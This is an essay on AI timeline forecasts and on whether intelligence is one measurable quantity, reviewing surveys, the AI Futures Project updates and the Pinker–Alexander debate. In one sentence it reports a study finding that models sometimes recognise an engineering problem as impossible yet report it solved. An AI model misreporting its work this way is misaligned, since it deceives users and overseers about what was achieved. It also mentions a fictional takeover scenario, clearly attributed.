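His complaint about reliability has held up better. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, among tasks agents attempted five times each, they passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. The average score hardly changed between runs because better results on some tasks cancelled out worse results on others, so looking only at the average would have missed the problem.

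The results in mathematics are compatible with the failures of consistency, because one good attempt is enough to solve a mathematical problem, while in most jobs the bad attempts matter too. Suppose a system solves a hard problem in only 1% of its attempts. If it makes 500 attempts and a checker can recognise a correct answer, its chance of at least one success is over 99%. But if a system makes 100 decisions in an office, each with a 99% chance of being right, and nobody checks them, its chance of getting them all right is only 37%.

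Some models are much more consistent than others, which suggests that inconsistency isn't a fixed property of the method. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found that one model's results varied on 18% of tasks and another's on 46%. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 engineering problems in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three. But the same tests showed that models sometimes notice that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved. Newer models in the comparison were not always more accurate than older ones, so the next release won't necessarily be more reliable.

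### Newport on scaling

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that companies are pursuing the wrong method. He thinks superintelligent machines, if possible at all, are many key innovations away, and that scaling language models, which means making them larger and training them with more data and computing power, "won't be nearly enough". He expects the companies to reply that their models will find the missing innovations themselves. He regards this as a recycled version of Good's idea from the 1960s that lets people avoid discussing technical details.

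Newport had raised a related doubt in an August 2025 *New Yorker* article called *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* AI has improved a lot since then. According to Todd, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and he had been more optimistic than most.

His explanation of the progress also shows why the claim about scaling is hard to use as a forecast. He says models have improved because companies train them on more text, give them practice with rewards for success, let them compute for longer before they answer, and build software that allows them to use tools and work as agents. Only the first of these four is scaling in the older sense. Newport could be right that scaling alone would fail, and the companies could still succeed because they also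 use the other three.

Many researchers shared his doubt. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a panel report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people who answered the panel's survey, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about method, so the answers imply a late date only if whatever else AGI requires will also take a long time to find. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, went from a new product in September 2024 to the standard approach within about a year.

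To support the claim that human-level AI is not coming soon, Newport would have to name a missing innovation and explain why it will probably take many years. Bostrom has named one candidate, the ability to keep learning on the job, but nobody knows how long that will take to develop. Newport also rightly stresses that AI includes more than language models, since the systems that study proteins and drive cars have little to do with them. But this makes the limits of language models a weaker reason to expect AI in general to stall.

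### Normal technology

A person can accept that AI is improving quickly and still doubt that it will soon change much. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, counts even these as normal technologies, and contrasts this view with the habit of treating AI as a separate species. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) points out that Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed AI was boring or unimportant.

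They distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models are the invention, and a code editor with built-in AI is an innovation, a product people can use. In the early stage of diffusion, individuals use the editor to write simple apps. Later, people change their habits to suit the technology, and software might become extremely personal. These stages move at different speeds. Electric motors were on sale in the 1880s, but American factories gained most from them in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors.

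Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to lag decades behind capability wherever mistakes are dangerous, because organisations and regulators limit how fast it spreads. They also think high scores on tests and exams are a poor guide to economic effects, since they measure progress in methods and not the usefulness of products. According to a course page from Aalborg University, Denmark could mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is a normal technology, but might need entirely new institutions if it isn't.

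The economy has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Todd reports that workers were using AI for 5.7% of their tasks at the end of 2025, and that AI has not yet had large effects on output or employment. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes how Walmart tried OpenAI's Instant Checkout, got underwhelming results, and did better with a chatbot inside its own app. A more capable model might not have made shoppers want to buy groceries that way. But companies' spending on AI has grown faster than expected. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

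Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that hospitals and courts will change overnight, but a weaker reason to doubt that human-level AI will arrive soon, because AI companies adopt their own inventions at once. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. If AI reaches human level through work inside a few companies, the rest of the economy could still look almost normal when it happens.

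*AI is not normal technology*, one of many replies to the essay, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true, and its writer admits to wanting the same. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it has no bearing on whether AI diffuses slowly.

OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Lovely's *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who declared that the idea of imminent AGI was now effectively proven wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor did not treat the disappointment as support for their own view. In their later essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that a single product should change anyone's mind about the direction of AI. The following year's results suggest that they were right not to rely on it.

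Naam uses measurements of real work to make a more direct case against "soon". The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by the time a skilled person would need for them. Most forecasters Todd discusses expected systems to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and systems reached that level in April. If the trend continued, AI would soon be completing tasks that take people months or years. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI succeeding only at much shorter tasks in everyday work. Between June and October, the length of the tasks that AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening.

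Naam's explanation is that benchmarks need tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that such tasks are tidier than most work. This fits the contrast between mathematics and an office. His evidence also has limits, because it covers only a few months and includes almost no data from Anthropic, which had not published equally detailed figures. But he compares two rates of improvement, which is much more direct evidence about timing than a list of things current models can't do.

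### What surveys of experts found

Surveys are supposed to capture typical opinions rather than the loudest ones. The medians that Bostrom quoted in 2014, including an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, come from a survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They sent the question to about 550 people, and 170 (31%) replied.

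Müller and Bostrom approached four groups. One had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many speakers and listeners were critical of large claims. Another had attended conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence and was committed to the view that researchers should pursue it. The other two were the members of a Greek AI association and the hundred most cited researchers in the field. The Oxford group had the highest response rate, at 65%, compared with 29% for the most cited researchers and 10% for the Greek association. It supplied 72 of the 170 answers, so its opinions strongly influenced the combined results.

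The enthusiasts differed from the other groups less about when human-level AI would arrive than about what would happen next. Their median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040, and the other groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050. The enthusiasts gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within thirty years of reaching that level, while the most cited researchers gave 50%.

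The table shows the dates by which respondents to several surveys gave an even chance of success.

| Year of survey | Who answered | What the machine must do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 people at a conference on general intelligence | Pass the Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | Reach human level | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
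| 2016 | 352 researchers published at leading AI conferences | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 such researchers | The same | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 such researchers | The same | 2047 |

Forecasts can depend greatly on the question and who answers it. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said in more than fifty years and 41% said never. Three years later, a different group answering a different question chose 2040.

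The wording of a question affects the answers even when the respondents are the same. The last three rows of the table come from a series that AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) continued with almost identical questions. In that survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. AI Impacts also asked some researchers when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely, and the even chance came only in 2116. Yet a job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap shows that many researchers had no settled date in mind.

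The method of calculation adds some uncertainty. Each researcher gave AI Impacts only three combinations of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must use judgement both to fit a complete curve to each person's three points and to combine thousands of curves into one. If a researcher gives a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2100, for instance, the three points do not determine the chance by 2060.

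The newest survey in the series dates from December 2024 and covers more than a thousand researchers. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. AI solved one less than two years after the survey. This is a reason to put little weight on expert opinions from before 2025, although the survey's other dates are not necessarily 28 years too late, since mathematics suits AI unusually well.

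*Introducing LEAP* presents a more recent expert panel that tried to avoid dates by describing whole scenarios. Its average member gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms any software engineer, develops new cancer cures and writes prize-worthy novels, and a 28% chance of slow progress. A commenter objected that this summary seriously misreports the answers. The wording could well matter, because if experts choose which of three descriptions fits best, some will choose "rapid" for a world that lacks part of what it describes, and 23% will then be too high for the full scenario.

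### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project is a small group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. Marcus called it "a work of fiction". When the group published the scenario, it considered 2027 the most likely single year but thought a later date was more likely than not.

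The dates in AI 2027 have since moved in both directions. In January 2026, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reported that the group behind the scenario now expected autonomous programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence in about 2034. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. An automated coder is an AI system good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

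In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened the dates slightly again in August. They also admitted a serious weakness in their method, which relied on METR's measurements of task length. They did not know what length of task would amount to full automation of programming, or whether any finite length would.

The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it without any human researchers than have the best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would put it past human level.

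Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. In August even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at under 4%. They then tried several ways of projecting the new evidence forward:

- If AI's judgement about which experiments to run keeps improving in a straight line at its recent rate, the superhuman researcher arrives in the second half of 2027.
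- If the share of research tasks that AI performs at Anthropic keeps growing as it has, the date is late 2027.
- If the speed-up that staff report in their own work keeps growing exponentially, the date is the middle of 2028.
- If their existing model is right but only the versions that match METR's estimate count, the middle estimate is February 2027.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on data from one company over a short period. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report as commercially sensitive, and that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and said the modelling might contain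 errors.

Other experts have become alarmed for a similar reason. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, since AI is speeding up research and might create a runaway loop. Mother Jones also describes the people who worry most about AI as a small world, and two of the most alarmed experts it quotes are married to each other. They may be right, but agreement among people who read the same report and talk to one another is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

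Others who take the danger seriously are less confident about the date. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the expected outcome. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls Anthropic's prediction very unlikely to come true, but considers AI that powerful more likely than not within ten years. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the same evidence as a strong reason to expect automated research sooner, but only a moderate one to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards.

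Forecasts change so much partly because the predicted date depends heavily on how fast progress accelerates. If human-level AI is eight years away at today's pace, it would be about five years away if the pace doubled every four years, and less than three if it doubled every year. A few months of noisy data can't reliably distinguish between these possibilities, so a forecaster who changes the date by several years after one report may be reasoning well. But both the old date and the new one deserve less confidence than they appear to have.

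### The record of confident dates

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but this took until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Sceptics often cite such predictions as evidence that people who expect human-level AI soon are always wrong.

These failed predictions are remembered because they were bold, but they were never typical of the field. In about 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Only 1% chose ten years and 17% chose twenty. The largest group, 25%, chose more than fifty years, which meant after about 2022.

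Confident predictions that an advance would take a long time have also failed. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before one beat people at Go, but it took 19.

Two recent reviews of AI forecasts appear to disagree. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions had come true. The correct one was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that almost everyone had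 underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public did so the most, but AI experts did too. Only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate progress, and Todd thinks that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of predictions. The Ledger collects the loudest claims and marks each as a hit or a miss, so a claim that comes true a few months late counts the same as one that is wrong by decades. Todd looks mainly at test scores and revenue, which have risen quickly, though he agrees that the forecasters who expected no large effects on employment were right. Hinton's prediction about radiologists is the most useful one for judging whether human-level AI is coming soon. He was right that AI would become good at reading scans, but wrong to infer that hospitals would stop needing radiologists.

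### Which reasons still hold

Three reasons for doubting that human-level AI is coming soon are no longer plausible: that language models can't discover anything new, that they inevitably lose track of a long argument, and that progress stopped with the models of 2025. Most researchers in 2023 expected human-level AI in the 2040s, but their forecast is now weak evidence because a similar group has proved badly wrong about mathematics.

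Present systems still give inconsistent answers, stop learning once their training ends, and do worse in messy work than in tests. As recently as July, the best models were also very poor at looking carefully at pictures. These weaknesses show that AI in December 2026 is not at human level in every respect, but not how long they will take to fix. Critics who think human-level AI is decades away need an argument about the speed of those fixes, and of the critics considered here, Naam comes closest to giving one. If the length of the real work tasks that AI can handle keeps growing as slowly as he reports, 2027 is much too early for human-level AI. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right and applies to other companies, that slow trend may not last.

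The evidence makes it a serious possibility that AI will reach human level by 2030 at the work people do on a computer. Anyone who gives this a probability close to zero is relying on arguments that have mostly failed, but near-certainty would put too much trust in a few months of data, largely from a single company. The case for 2030 is much weaker under the wider definition of human-level AI, which includes looking carefully at unfamiliar things and working with one's hands.

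## Whether intelligence is one quantity that machines can keep increasing

Steven Pinker accepts that machines could think, but he believes most forecasts of superintelligence misunderstand what intelligence is. They describe it as something a machine can have more and more of, until it has far more than any person. Pinker doubts that better machines would be approaching any single thing that deserves the name "superintelligence". His acceptance of machine intelligence fits his long support for the computational theory of mind, which explains thought as information processing. He credits Turing and others with making it possible to study the mind without believing in spirits.

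### Pinker's argument from mechanisms

In the summer of 2022, Pinker debated this with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog. Pinker complained that most definitions of artificial general intelligence are circular or mystical. Defining it as a machine "smarter than people in every way" is circular until somebody explains "smarter", he said, and a machine that can solve any problem would be magic. He accepted that psychologists measure something real when they measure general intelligence in people. But he compared it to a car's horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how the car moves.

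New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) connects this attitude with Pinker's research on regular and irregular verbs. Pinker holds that English speakers produce "walked" by applying a rule and "went" by looking it up in memory. On that account, someone could be good with one of these mechanisms and poor with the other, and a whole mind would contain many more than the two needed for the past tense.

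Aaronson's best example was a simulation of Albert Einstein's brain running a thousand times faster. Einstein worked on his theory of gravity from 1907 to 1915, and the simulation could do eight years of thinking in about three days. It would be a superintelligence in one of Bostrom's senses, and it would outperform Einstein without any need for a scale of intelligence, because it would do the same work in less time. So the idea of superintelligence is at least coherent. The example doesn't show that anyone can build such a simulation, or that it could think of anything Einstein couldn't.

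The argument resumed in September 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had helped to write *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined on the grounds that such debates are a spectator sport, and gave his reasons for doubting the scenarios in writing. The first of them combines two separate points: every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and none can learn about the world except by observation and experiment. (Pinker also thinks that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, which is a different issue.)

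In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone in 2030. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) condenses the essay's view of intelligence to "a mechanism, not an elixir" and asks Alexander, "Smarter at what?"

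Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect companies to release them so recklessly, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the September letter. He now treats AI-assisted bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained agents as real dangers.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander argues that this underestimate was no accident, because Pinker had been making it since 2019. In 2022 Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably give the number of trophies on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected larger models to get this right, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, and GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models at the time could not infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. He also doubted that AI would "improve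 exponentially", which was an odd thing for him to doubt, since only a quantity can grow exponentially.

The failed forecasts make Pinker's account of intelligence much less useful to a sceptic, though they don't refute it. A collection of mechanisms can improve too, and he may have underestimated how many of them a network could learn from text. But if Pinker can't tell in advance which problems a machine will keep failing at, then "good at some problems and bad at others" gives no reason to expect lasting failure at any particular problem.

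Alexander agrees that progress will level off eventually, but says that nobody has a compelling argument for putting the ceiling at any particular height, including just below the human level. This is fair, though it doesn't show that the ceiling is high. One reason it might be near the human level is that language models learn from human writing, and a perfect imitator would be only as good as the people it imitates.

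The evidence suggests that machines can sometimes exceed this ceiling. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network only on chess games between players rated up to 1,000, and it played at about 1,500. Different players make different mistakes, so a network that learns what they usually do can avoid many of them. Practice with automatic checking goes further, most obviously in mathematics, because the checker can confirm a correct answer that no human has found before. The ceiling is more plausible for work in which nobody can tell whether an answer is better than a good human one.

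Alexander also answers the complaint that AI is "spiky", with some abilities far ahead of others. He argues that if every ability keeps improving, even the weakest will eventually pass the human level. Suppose people score 100 at programming, conversation and inspecting pictures, and a machine scores 300, 90 and 10. If the machine's scores double every year, it overtakes people at conversation in the first year and at inspecting pictures in the fourth. It is then better than people at all three, though its abilities are as uneven as before.

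That conclusion depends on the weakest ability continuing to grow. If the picture score rises by 10 points in the first year and each later gain is half the one before, it never gets past 30. Alexander gives good evidence that the typical ability has kept rising, but his argument requires the slowest ones to rise too. Vision is the one to track most closely, because Google researchers reported in *Humanity's First Exam* that errors in perception caused 73% of models' wrong answers to questions people find easy.

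### Machines that can never be large

Alexander uses a parody to show what he thinks is wrong with Pinker's reasoning. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, published by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues in 2017, argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human. In Alexander's retelling, people who speculate about larger machines naively treat size as one quantity that runs from microbes through short and tall people to elephants and beyond, when everything is big in some ways and small in others. A snake may be many feet long but only a few inches high, and a bubble has a large surface but hardly any substance. On this reasoning, it would be unsophisticated to say that a machine could be "bigger" than a person.

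Alexander argues that most words are vague in close cases but clear in extreme ones. People can disagree about whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one, but a cruise ship is clearly bigger than either.

The joke counts against the view that having many dimensions is enough to make comparison meaningless. The ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than the person, so it is larger however the dimensions are weighted. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence uses the same kind of comparison, since it requires a system to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains and doesn't depend on a total score. But the joke doesn't show whether AI will turn out like the ship or like the snake. In 2026 AI is still much like the snake, ahead of people on some dimensions and behind on others.

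When neither side is ahead in everything, which one counts as more intelligent depends on what "intelligence" means. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* begins with someone defining it as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and a friend asking whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. If intelligence means skill with abstract ideas, the ranking changes completely. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Pinker rejects the idea of intelligence as "a quantity of power", and he is right that intelligence and power are different things.

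### Ranking and measuring

Notes from the Circus objects more narrowly that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence is a quantity. Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school student and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, then extrapolated the trend to AGI by 2027. Both claims assume a scale with equal steps. But the progression from preschool to high school may be only a series of changes that human children happen to go through in order, rather than movement along a scale.

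This complaint is sound, but it applies only to some forecasts. Geologists rank minerals by seeing which scratches which. On the traditional scale corundum is 9 and diamond is 10, but diamond is several times as hard, so the scale can't be used to work out how hard an "11" would be. It is still good enough to establish that diamond is harder than chalk. Similarly, Aschenbrenner needs a unit of intelligence to draw his line, but Alexander can say without one that later models are better than earlier ones and that some future model will be better than people.

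IQ scores rank people relative to a population. An IQ of 130 means a score higher than about 98% of the population's, not 30% more intelligence than an IQ of 100. On the usual scale, an IQ of 200 would belong to roughly one person in 76 billion, and an IQ of 1,000 has no useful meaning. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania and Pinker discuss whether arguments about general intelligence in humans have encouraged people to picture a linear scale. If so, people have read more into IQ tests than the tests support.

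### What a common factor is

Alexander's main evidence is that abilities tend to rise and fall together. Psychologists have known this about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. They call the common element *g*, for general intelligence.

One standard way to extract such a factor starts by putting all the tests on the same footing, so that each has the same average and the same spread. A computer then looks for the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from person to person. This is the first principal component. If the tests are closely related, that one number captures most of the differences between people, and if they are unrelated it captures little. When there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, which is not negative, the component's share of the total variation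 is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

With eight tests, the shares are as follows.

| Correlation between any two tests | Share captured by one number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 0.3 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 56% |
| 0.77 | 80% |
| 1 | 100% |

In ordinary sets of human mental tests, a single general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores. That is far more than unrelated abilities would produce, but half or more of the variation still comes from other sources.

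Alexander cites similar findings for rats, primates and birds, and suggests that the factor may depend on something as simple as the number of neurons. The animal evidence is less direct than this suggests. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland counted published reports of tool use, innovation, learning from others and similar behaviour in 62 primate species, rather than testing the animals. They found that species with many reports of one kind of behaviour tended to have many of the others. Evan MacLean's best-known comparison, which included birds, used two tests of self-control on 36 species. These results fit the common-sense view that chimpanzees are cleverer than mice, but two tests of self-control are weak evidence for a general factor.

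For language models, Alexander relies on a 2024 study by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto. They ran a principal component analysis on the scores of dozens of openly available models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component captured about 80% of the variation, and the first three together about 97%. The 80% applies to the whole set of tests, so the share for an individual test can be lower, although Alexander describes it as the share of the variance in a model's scores on "any benchmark". The second and third components mainly reflected reasoning and programming, so a single number doesn't capture all the differences between the models.

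### What the factor leaves open

A strong common factor does not require a single mechanism. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores will correlate even if the mind consists of a huge number of small, independent abilities, as long as each test draws on many of them and different tests share some. Pinker, whose comparison with horsepower allows for a common factor, can therefore accept all the findings of Spearman and of Ruan and colleagues without giving up his view that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms.

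A common factor may also come from a cause outside the abilities. Among children between five and fifteen, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words will not make her feet grow. Similarly, Ruan and colleagues' sample ranged from small, cheap models to large, expensive ones, and a company that spends more on training usually gets a model that is better at everything. These differences in spending would produce a strong common factor even if no skill helped any other.

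The cause hardly matters for Alexander's immediate purpose. If spending more on training improves nearly every skill, then spending still more will probably produce a model that is better at nearly everything, just as a child will probably have both bigger feet and a larger vocabulary a year from now. But the cause matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion, which requires that improving one ability improves others.

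A factor also depends on which models are studied. Most of those in the 2024 study differed mainly in how much general text they had learned from. Since then, companies have also trained models heavily on particular kinds of work, especially programming and mathematics. This training could improve some abilities without improving the rest, so a correlation from 2024 may overstate how closely the abilities of the newest models are connected.

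### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Alexander's other piece of evidence is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which the research group Epoch AI publishes. He calls it a sort of IQ for AI. It deals with two problems in testing: no model has taken every test, and old tests stop being informative once every new model gets nearly everything right.

Epoch's method, which Ho and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*. It also gives each test a slope *a*, which says how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

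1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

If a test has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should get 27% of it right, a model at 160 should get half, and a model at 174 should get 80%. A computer searches for the capabilities (*C*), difficulties (*D*) and slopes (*a*) that best reproduce all the recorded scores. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared if a chain of other models and tests connects them.

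In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous best of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Zvi says in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable. Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate.

These numbers have no natural zero. Epoch originally fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, but it could have chosen 30 and 50. A model at 174 is therefore not 16% more capable than a model at 150. Equal gaps are meaningful, though, because on any given test an extra ten points always multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. The scale therefore has equal steps, which partly answers Notes from the Circus. But the steps measure success on the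 kinds of tests Epoch includes, and they would mean something different with different tests.

The index can't prove that capability is a single quantity, because that assumption is built into its formula. Given people's scores in weightlifting and crossword puzzles, the same method would still assign each person one number. Accurate predictions would count as evidence. If the formula can use models' scores on some tests to predict their scores on others, then one number is a good summary of how those models differ.

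A single score would be a bad summary of how models differ from people. People easily beat all six models on the visual test described in the previous section, while the best models now do things in research mathematics that almost no one can. The formula would have to place people far above the models to explain the visual test and far below them to explain the mathematics, and no value of *C* can do both. So Pinker is right that there is currently no single scale with people at one point and machines approaching it from below. A rising ECI shows that machines are improving at what Epoch tests, but not how far they are from matching people in all areas.

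### Abilities that nobody tests

According to Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*, psychologists keep finding a general factor of intelligence because they keep testing problems that have clear answers, such as "What's the cube root of 38,126?" Ordinary tests can't include a question like "How do I live a good life?", which has no clear answer. The essay calls the ability to solve the first kind of problem objective intelligence and the ability to solve the second kind subjective intelligence, and argues that AI has only the first. It says people who expect superintelligence think that enough of one resource can be traded for any other, as in the board game Settlers of Catan.

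Philosophers have made similar points about people. Curry, in *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever*, cites Gilbert Ryle's long list of ways to be intelligent, including being careful, witty, observant, prudent and wise, and says that IQ tests miss most of them. Someone can be quick-witted but injudicious, for example. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview by Arnold (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane finds the idea of intelligence problematic and thinks that AI makers understand it too narrowly. Unlike Pinker, Crane also argues that AI systems are just computers and have no minds. But a person can reject a single scale of intelligence and still accept that machines could think.

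In humans, *g* predicts some abilities that the usual tests don't measure. Krolo and Bates (2026), in *Bright People Know More About Wine*, gave 525 people a short intelligence test and a test of wine knowledge. People who scored one standard deviation higher in intelligence scored about 0.31 standard deviations higher on wine, even though few people have much to gain from knowing about it. The link was stronger among those whose work involved wine, which suggests that intelligence helps people learn from experience but doesn't replace it. Because the wine test had right answers, this result can't show whether *g* extends to questions that have none.

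Alexander says the models with the best scores are also better at "fuzzy" skills, such as noticing what situation they are in, acting on their own initiative and keeping long projects going. This is some evidence against dividing intelligence sharply into two kinds. The case for a gap is strongest in writing, where *Infinite midwit* finds AI prose grammatically faultless but lifeless. A gap there might mean AI falls short of Bostrom's standard of "virtually all domains". It would offer less reassurance about the consequences, because a machine that writes dull essays could still outclass every human engineer, hacker and biologist.

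### What thinking can't supply

Pinker's other point, that knowledge of the world comes only from observation and experiment, is true, and a common factor in test scores could not refute it. It is less clear how tightly this limits machine intelligence.

Suppose that one of 1,000 switches controls a light, and an investigator can ask only yes-or-no questions to find it. Asking about the switches one at a time takes about 500 questions on average. Asking whether the switch is among the first 500, and then continuing to halve the possibilities, takes at most ten. That fiftyfold improvement comes from intelligence alone. But no investigator can guarantee finding the switch in nine questions, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2⁹ = 512 possibilities. Greater intelligence gets more out of each observation, but only up to a mathematical limit.

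How close people already are to that limit varies by field. Pure mathematics requires no observations, which is partly why AI has advanced so far in it. In physics, Einstein's theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured in the nineteenth century, so the simulated Einstein could have found that support without any new observations. But the most famous test of the theory required photographs of stars near the Sun during a total eclipse, and the simulation would have had to wait for those until May 1919. In medicine, finding out whether a drug helps people live ten years longer may take ten years.

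Pinker has a good argument against a machine that works out everything from first principles, or a superintelligence that cures every disease over a weekend, but a much weaker one against machines that far surpass people. A machine could depend on observation, as human scientists do, and still be far ahead of them if it needed only a tenth as many experiments. AI systems can also ask people to carry out experiments, or run robotic laboratories themselves.

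### Whether Chalmers needs a single scale

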